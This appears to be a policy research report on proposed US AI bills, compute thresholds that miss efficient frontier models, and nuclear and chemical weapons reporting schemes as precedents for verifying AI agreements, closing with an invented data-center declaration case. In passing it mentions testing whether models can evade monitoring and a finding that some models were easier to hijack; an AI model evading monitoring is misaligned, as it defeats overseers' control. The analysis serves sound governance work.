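Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, including one covering incident reporting and outside audits, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

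The most developed proposals appeared around the start of December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them: a draft of the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for testing advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. MONITOR would require approval before a company released an advanced model, which the journalists describe as formalizing the Trump administration's current practice. FRONTIER would set no binding federal safety standards. MONITOR and FRONTIER would both rely on independent organizations to do the testing.

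SAFE goes further by placing government evaluators inside the companies, where they would test models before even internal use. The government could also limit how fast a company's models improved and require human oversight of AI research. With evaluators in a developer's offices, the government would learn comparatively little new from periodic written reports.

Most of SAFE's measures would take effect only after 18 months, so even if Congress had passed it in December 2026, they would have started around June 2028. Bills that haven't passed when the current Congress ends in early January will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so developers might have to report to both the federal government and the states.

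Without waiting for a bill, the White House's AI task force, the SI Force, has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. Because no statute backs this requirement, a later president could drop it as easily as the 2024 proposal was dropped.

### Models under the threshold

All the duties in the table depend on how much computation a developer used, and new evidence suggests that this is a poor guide to which models matter. Anthropic's Claude models are among the most capable in the world. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, reports that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan, 2026).

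Anthropic's counting method doesn't seem to account for this. A forum post in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that the company's figure includes the later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its successes. BIS's definition of training included those stages, and California's does too.

If one of these models took 6 × 10^25 operations to train, the run would not have triggered a notice under the BIS proposal. The model would not be a frontier model under California's law, so Anthropic would not have to publish a safety report when releasing it, and an incident involving it probably would not count as a critical safety incident. New York's law has the same threshold and normally would not cover the model either. The EU would require a notification because its threshold is 10^25 operations. If the model took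 only 8 × 10^24 operations, it would fall below that threshold too, and would be covered only if the Commission noticed and designated it.

Anthropic as a company would probably still be covered. If only "most" models were below the threshold, some were above it. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thought that the largest Claude models had probably exceeded it. One such model is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer in California, with duties for that model.

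The BIS proposal might have covered even more. Once a company had sent a notice about one large run or cluster, the proposal would have required BIS to ask about its work on "dual-use foundation models" in general. It defined these by their size in parameters, their breadth and their dangerous abilities, with no minimum number of operations. This wording would have let BIS ask about smaller models, although a company might have resisted because BIS said that it meant the rule to cover models meeting its technical conditions.

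Reporting rules can miss a developer whose models all stay below the threshold, even if those models pose risks. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) gave the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose latest models California's threshold would not cover, even though US government tests had found them far easier to hijack than similar American models.

The problem is likely to grow, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Nesov guessed that techniques that became available in 2026 cut the requirement to about a third. If so, a developer could use 10^26 operations to match a model that once took 3 × 10^26. California's law applies only above 10^26, so it would cover the old model but not the new one.

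Capability can also rise for reasons largely unrelated to the size of the first stage of training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives Kaplan's example of three Claude models, Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. They were almost equally good at predicting text after that first stage, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Reinforcement learning can account for such differences. The computing operations it uses still count toward the legal thresholds, so the example doesn't show that a compute threshold must fail.

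Checking whether a developer has exceeded the threshold is also difficult. Nesov had earlier estimated that one family of Claude models took about 3 × 10^26 operations, and after Anthropic's disclosure he considered a figure about four times lower. If a well-informed outsider can be off by that much, a state official would struggle to tell whether a company's claim to be under the threshold was true without seeing its records.

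Lowering the threshold is the obvious fix, but it would bring in more companies. In October 2026 the investor David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, attacked a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written and that set a threshold of 10^25. He warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He is right that a fixed threshold covers more firms each year, because computing gets cheaper. But a revenue test like California's can spare small companies the heavier duties even when the threshold is low.

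Another option is to use the threshold to identify companies rather than models. A developer that had trained at least one model above 10^26 operations would report on all its advanced models, including efficient ones below the threshold. This would have covered the Claude models that California's law does not, but it would leave out a company like DeepSeek if none of its models exceeded the threshold.

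Legislators could also base the duty on what a model can do. Kaplan's own proposal, which concerns limits on AI progress rather than reporting, combines tests of finished models' capabilities, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI contributes to building its successors. However, capability tests can't provide the six months' notice that BIS could ask for, because that notice relies on the developer estimating its computation before training starts. Legislators could avoid relying on either measure alone by setting a low compute threshold for early notice, then using capability tests to decide how much more the developer must report.

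## Whether the nuclear scheme is a sound precedent for AI companies

The nuclear scheme is a fairly good precedent for making AI companies report to their own government. It is a much weaker one for a declaration that rival governments would rely on. The argument for copying it has five premises:

1. A government can compel private firms to supply the information that a treaty requires.
2. Firms can tell from a published list whether they have something to report.
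3. The cost is bearable.
4. The government can protect commercial and military secrets.
5. Other states gain confidence from the resulting declaration.

A government that only wants to know what its own companies are building could manage with little more than the first three, but an international agreement would need all five.

### Compelling firms to report

The Act turned a promise to the IAEA into an enforceable duty on private firms, and firms do send reports.

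A skeptic could answer that companies have little reason to resist nuclear reporting, since most reports take a few hours and reveal little. An AI developer, by contrast, might have to describe a model that its competitors don't know about, and a maximum fine of $39,106 wouldn't persuade such a company to report. No penalty under the Act appears to have been published, so nobody knows how well the Act works against a company that resists.

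These are fair points, but legislatures can set higher fines, as New York did with penalties of up to $3 million. BIS also runs a more demanding scheme under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons and requires its members to declare civil chemical plants and admit inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). A 1998 law makes American companies cooperate. BIS's 2025 *Supporting Statement for Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration and Report Handbook and Forms* counts 21 inspections of American plants in a year, so commercial firms comply with duties much heavier than the nuclear ones.

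The American nuclear scheme suggests that a national government could collect hardware reports from AI companies for years before any international body existed to receive a declaration. The IAEA has no power over a zirconium company, so Congress supplied the power to require reports. This suggests that Krawec (2026) is too pessimistic in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, which assessed 24 of the IAEA's tools for use on AI. Krawec rated a "hardware inventory report", in which companies would list the equipment in their data centers, as having low feasibility because a central body with the power to demand such lists would have to exist first.

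A harder problem is that AI work can be moved abroad. If an American company opens a centrifuge workshop in another country, that country can declare it. But a developer in California can train a model remotely on rented machines overseas, and the nuclear Act covers only persons in the United States. Congress went further in the chemical weapons law, whose prohibitions also apply to American nationals abroad. An AI law would need a similar provision for training runs.

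### Recognizing what to report

Computing clusters are well suited to a list of items that companies must report. The list can set a numerical threshold for them, as it can for reactor-grade zirconium tubes, and the owner knows how many chips it bought.

The government would also find it easier to identify the owners of AI chips. BIS may never hear of a general engineering company that makes one unusual nuclear part, but advanced AI chips come from a few manufacturers with sales records. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners even from public information. But Epoch AI located the buildings for only 15 percent of the chips, so a report that gave only an address would add a good deal.

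Research is much harder to list. The single form a year on privately funded research may mean that hardly any company does such work, in which case it doesn't show whether firms can recognize reportable research. Or it may mean that some start-ups don't know they have to report, in which case the list is failing for the kind of work most like AI research. One form a year is far too little evidence that a list of research topics would work for AI developers, whose research is mostly private.

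A government would also struggle to notice what an AI company left out of its reports. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out about half of them using less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide, an amount Scher calls effectively undetectable. The nuclear scheme's test of whether research is "specifically related" to a listed process would also work badly for AI, because a general improvement in training may turn out to matter most for the largest models.

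One reply is that the rules could list organizations instead of topics. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI, and many of them work for well-known companies. Under the kind of treaty Scher examines, which would ban some AI research, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic would declare themselves to the authorities and accept monitoring. They might have to register research plans in advance, or submit statements signed by five or more employees from different divisions.

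The extra signatures would improve on the nuclear form, which only one official signs. But a list of organizations would still leave out an unknown start-up or an academic with a good idea and eight chips.

*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) raises a different difficulty. The same cluster can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, whereas chemical inspectors can often just check whether a substance is present. This is a serious problem for inspections, but it matters less for reports, because a firm can count its chips without deciding whether they are dangerous. Hundreds of American plants already report that they make ordinary organic chemicals without having to make that judgment.

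### What short yearly forms show about cost

Companies nationwide spend a total of about 627 hours a year on nuclear reporting, once BIS's arithmetic is corrected. This is good evidence that short forms about slow-moving activities take little time to complete, but we can infer almost nothing from it about how long it would take to describe work that changes every few weeks. An AI company might start and abandon hundreds of experiments in a year, and someone would have to decide which of them to report.

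The time reporting takes therefore depends on what companies must report. If a form covering only a cluster's address, owner and capacity took three and a half hours, like the zirconium company's forms, filing it every quarter would take 14 hours a year. BIS's 2024 proposal, which also covered security and safety tests, came to about 333 hours per company. A report on every substantial experiment could take far longer, but neither scheme provides a basis for estimating the time.

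A company that spends billions of dollars on computing could afford even thousands of hours of paperwork. The premise is therefore probably true of the largest developers, though not because of the nuclear figures. This reasoning doesn't apply to small companies, and a rule that made researchers wait for approval could cost much more than the paperwork.

Inspections would add to companies' costs. In the chemical scheme, they account for 12,117 of the 15,815 hours that BIS attributes to industry, or 577 hours per inspection. The average inspected company spends $11,928.

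The bigger obstacle may be the government's ability to run such a scheme. BIS needs only two half-time employees for the nuclear reports, but few officials could tell whether an AI company's account of its research was complete. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. They also estimate that AI capabilities change on cycles of six to 24 months. The White House renews its approval of BIS's nuclear forms about every three years, so an AI form on that schedule would have to cover up to six cycles.

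Treaty work is also a small part of what the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does. Its *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) requested $303 million, including $3.6 million for the Chemical Weapons Convention and $5.5 million for "nonproliferation and treaty compliance", which together make up about 3 percent of the total. An AI reporting office inside BIS would need its own funding, because otherwise export enforcement would probably take priority.

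### Commercial secrets and military customers

A report on a computing cluster would reveal about as much as a report on a tube factory. Competitors can already locate a large data center from building permits and satellite images. Reports on research would be more sensitive, because a two-sentence description of an idea may be enough for a competitor to try it.

Industries with valuable research have resisted this kind of scheme before. In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against a verification protocol for the treaty banning biological weapons because they feared losing trade secrets, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). AI developers also have valuable research to protect, which makes them more like drug companies than like makers of zirconium tubes.

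AI companies might also have to admit inspectors they would welcome less than those allowed in under the nuclear Act, who work for an international agency. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 33 arms control treaties and found that those between two countries used the countries' own inspectors 95 percent of the time. An agreement mainly between the United States and China could therefore bring Chinese officials to American data centers.

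A 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles offers a precedent for placing foreign inspectors at a private company. Soviet inspectors spent 13 years at a Utah plant owned by the company Hercules, but their job was to monitor what left the plant. The equivalent for AI would be counting the chips that enter and leave a data center, which is much easier for a company to accept than a visit to its researchers.

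The national security exclusion is the weakest part of the precedent. Several leading AI developers might want military customers, and the Defense Department defines "direct national security significance" very broadly. An AI law with the same definition could exclude those companies from the declaration.

A national security exclusion like the one in the nuclear scheme wouldn't automatically exempt a whole AI company. The nuclear exclusion applies to activities, places and information, so if a developer had one defense contract, its other work would still have to be declared. The department must also try managed access before it excludes anything.

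Military AI work is hard to separate from other AI work. The zirconium company could lock its defense laboratory and show inspectors the factory next door. An AI developer may run a military customer's model on the same machines as everyone else's and move it to different machines overnight, so any part of the cluster might hold secret work on the day of a visit. The nuclear practice is to leave out of the declaration anything inspectors can't visit and any entry with missing information. Applied to a shared cluster, those rules could easily exclude the whole building.

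The clusters left out of the declaration would probably include some of the largest, since a military customer would want the best models. A government collecting reports for its own use would still get all of them, because in the nuclear scheme Commerce receives the report even when the IAEA doesn't. But a rival reading the declaration would not see the entries it cared about most.

### Whether a rival could rely on the declaration

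The United States is legally allowed to have nuclear weapons, so its nuclear declaration was not meant to prove that it was keeping to a limit. Leaving a factory out of the declaration therefore makes no other country less safe.

An AI agreement would differ from the nuclear scheme because each country would need to know whether the other's declaration was complete. Suppose two countries agree not to train models above a certain size. Each gives up something valuable because it believes the other is doing the same. If the United States left one large cluster off its list, its rival might be keeping to the limit alone. The IAEA can't tell from the American nuclear declaration whether that declaration is complete.

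The simple argument for the nuclear precedent fails because no state has ever relied on the American nuclear declaration for its security. The declaration's history therefore can't show whether one like it would reassure a state that did. The IAEA never objected to the national security exclusion, but it had nothing to lose by staying silent.

The Additional Protocol also applies in countries that have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, such as Japan and Germany. Their protocols have no national security exclusion, and the IAEA uses them to look for undeclared work. People designing an AI agreement should therefore study how Japanese and German companies report. But this doesn't make the American version a sound precedent, because the United States has made no such promise and its protocol has a national security exclusion.

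*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) recommends building a partial verification system early, with legal powers and precedents that let governments close its gaps quickly once they have the political will. The United States took more than ten years to bring its protocol into force, mostly because its agencies disagreed, so having the offices and forms ready would be very useful. This supports collecting reports early, but it does not give a rival any reason to believe the first declarations.

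A rival's confidence would have to come mostly from checks on the declaration. Krawec attributes the IAEA's success to comparing what states report with what inspectors find and what other sources reveal. Koopmanschap and Barten give declarations a similar role for AI. Countries would bring most existing chips under control by declaring them when they joined an agreement, and other methods would then be used to find the rest.

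Those methods work well only for large buildings. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably find data centers that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips, but might miss smaller ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of an agreement to fail as dangerous models come to need less computing power. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests further checks, such as asking suppliers of specialized data center parts for their records and confirming that a building has no hidden rooms.

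The proposals also assume that the great powers will want to verify compliance themselves. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty under which the United States and China would receive declarations, monitoring data and inspection results to support their own verification. An American right to omit entries without explanation would fit very badly into such a treaty.

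### The chemical weapons rules as a closer model

The chemical weapons rules are a better precedent because the United States has accepted the ban that its declaration helps to verify. BIS warns that if the United States stopped reporting, it would be in "technical non-compliance". Other members could then suspend its rights and restrict chemical trade with it. Under the Additional Protocol, by contrast, the United States has the right to leave a sensitive factory out of its declaration.

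The convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 covers those with little or no peaceful use, while Schedules 2 and 3 cover chemicals with legitimate uses. Plants that make large amounts of other organic chemicals must report too. (The chemical rules call a company's own filing a "declaration", but it goes to BIS first, just as a nuclear report does.)

BIS says it received 675 filings in a year, but its table shows that this total includes 21 inspections, so the real number is 654. BIS doesn't give the number of plants. An older, undated U.S. Government bulletin reported more than 640 plant sites, 97 percent of them open to inspection. The number now is probably nearer 500, because makers of unlisted organic chemicals, by far the largest group, sent 492 annual filings, some of which may be corrections.

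| | Nuclear scheme | Chemical scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the United States that the declaration helps to verify | None | Complete ban on chemical weapons |
| Defense Department locations | The government can leave them out | The department submits its own declarations |
| Company filings in a year | 308 forms | 654 filings |
| Inspections in a year | No published number | 21 |
| Advance notice from companies | None | 200 days for new Schedule 1 production; yearly forecasts for Schedules 2 and 3 |
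| How companies file | On paper | Online or on paper |
| Hours for companies | About 627, without visits | 15,815, mostly for inspections |

The number of inspections is unlikely to rise much. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility agreements* (2024) caps visits to Schedule 3 plants and makers of unlisted organic chemicals at 20 a year nationwide.

Members had 5,502 declarable facilities worldwide at the end of 2024, of which 5,072 were open to inspection (OPCW, 2025). Inspectors carried out 200 industry inspections that year. At that rate, the average plant would wait about 25 years for a visit.

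The inspections turned up a lot of poor paperwork. Inspectors recommended adding information to the declarations in 108 of the 200 cases, and found three plants that were not subject to inspection and had been selected only because of mistakes in their declarations. Countries also reported 807 transfers of listed chemicals above the threshold, 567 of which had discrepancies. Yet inspectors recorded no "uncertainties" at any plant. An AI scheme could probably work despite similar errors, as long as someone checked the declarations and asked about discrepancies.

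Mandatory reporting might not work against a determined cheat. The OPCW could never verify that Syria's declaration was accurate and complete, and it identified Syrian forces as responsible for some of the chemical attacks that took place after the country joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013. The convention lets any member demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" in another, which is a strong remedy on paper. But no member had ever requested one, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), although its inspectors had visited industrial plants 4,891 times.

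Andersson Sundén and colleagues think that members are reluctant to accuse a suspected country when it has a powerful ally. They propose that unusual computing activity automatically trigger an AI inspection, so that no government has to make the accusation. They also recommend modelling an AI inspectorate's work with industry on the OPCW's.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is also an imperfect precedent, because it bans chemical weapons programs for all members and so leaves the United States no lawful program to hide. Military AI would probably stay legal under any agreement that the great powers would sign. An AI declaration would therefore have to prove compliance with a limit, as chemical declarations do, while protecting secret military work, as nuclear declarations do, and neither scheme has had to do both.

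### A hypothetical case: a developer with a defense contract reports a new cluster

In this invented case, the United States, China and several other countries agree to declare every AI cluster with a maximum speed of at least 10^20 operations per second. They also agree to tell one another before training any model with more than 10^27 operations. Congress passes a law modeled on the nuclear Act, and the Commerce Department writes the rules.

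An American developer plans to open a cluster of exactly that speed on 1 June 2028. It will hold about 100,000 H100 chips, divided equally among four halls. The company will train its own models in three halls and run a secret model for the Defense Department in the fourth.

The duty to report works much the same way for AI companies as for nuclear firms. The law makes failing to report an offense, the rules state the threshold, and the company's engineers can tell when a cluster meets it. The AI rules need one change, because a data center may have one company that owns the building, another that owns the chips and a third that rents the chips. They should require the chip owner to report and the tenants to supply what the owner doesn't know.

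The developer can use the nuclear forms for certification and contacts almost unchanged. A third form would give the cluster's capacity as a rounded figure, like a factory's production. But the nuclear deadline is too late to be useful, because the developer could break the limit before any other country had officially heard of the cluster. The company would report by 31 January 2029 and the declaration would go out by 15 May, 348 days after the cluster opened. At 40 percent of its maximum speed, the whole cluster could complete a run of 10^27 operations in 289 days.

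The rule for new Schedule 1 chemical plants, which requires 200 days' notice, would solve this. The developer would report by 14 November 2027, and the Defense Department could take its full 60 days, until 13 January 2028, to review the entry. Agencies would then have 80 days to settle disagreements before 2 April, when Congress would have to receive its own 60 days' notice. The declaration could then go out on the day the cluster opened.

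The security review needs more changes than any other stage. The clause requiring contractors to warn the Defense Department applies to certain nuclear-related contracts, so the department would have to write one for AI. The rule that an agency must exclude an entry when the agency lacks information would also have to be dropped, and the department couldn't be allowed to exclude a whole building because of one hall in it.

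A better rule would allow the fourth hall to stay closed to inspectors but require the United States to declare the hall's capacity. The company would have to keep the secret model on machines in that hall, which would give it less flexibility. Other countries could then estimate how much computing the hall might do, while the model stayed secret. Running alone at 40 percent of its maximum speed, the closed hall would need more than three years to perform 10^27 operations.

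Commerce would then combine the entry with others, as it does now, and send Congress a bare list instead of a full draft like the one that leaked in 2009. The declaration would need updating more than once a year, because the developer might double the cluster's size within months.

In September 2028, China asks about the cluster because its satellite images show enough cooling equipment for 130,000 chips. BIS writes to the developer, which has 15 days to answer. Up to this point, the nuclear rule works unchanged. The company replies that it installed extra cooling for a later expansion, and encloses its delivery records. The government should have a deadline for passing on the question and the answer, which the nuclear rules don't set. The government should also lose its right to refuse an explanation without offering other evidence, because a rival could not tell such a refusal from cheating.

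China isn't satisfied and asks for a visit. The nuclear procedure for notice, consent and warrants can stay the same, since the Fourth Amendment protects AI companies too. If the developer refuses, extra cooling may not be enough evidence for a warrant, so the AI rules should also provide for choosing some clusters at random each year. The OPCW already selects many chemical plants this way. The nuclear treaty's ban on systematic checks would have to be dropped.

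The Bureau of Industry and Security would escort the inspectors, as it does under both existing schemes. Its *Lessons learned from industry inspections* tells chemical companies that inspectors can check the whole declared plant site, so the developer should make sure the declaration marks the closed hall before the inspectors arrive. In the other three halls, the escorts could cover the screens while the inspectors counted chips. A day's notice is short enough to keep the count reliable, because nobody could quietly remove 30,000 chips overnight.

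Counting chips doesn't show what they have computed. An employee could delete the relevant files in minutes, and the nuclear Act keeps most research data from inspectors. An AI law would therefore have to make developers keep records of their large training runs and let inspectors see a limited part of those records. Koopmanschap and Barten describe methods that could help, such as measuring power use and network traffic or rerunning a declared job to see whether the result matches.

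Some of these techniques aren't ready, but Scher and Thiergart argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that physical access to data centers can often make up for missing technology. Governments could practice verification before they have a treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes inspecting data centers abroad, in person or by video, to confirm that exported American chips are where they should be, and treats these inspections as a trial for later agreements.

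The inspectors in this case would still not see the fourth hall. They could ask to measure the electricity going into it, which would let them check that it held about 25,000 chips without learning what the chips were doing.
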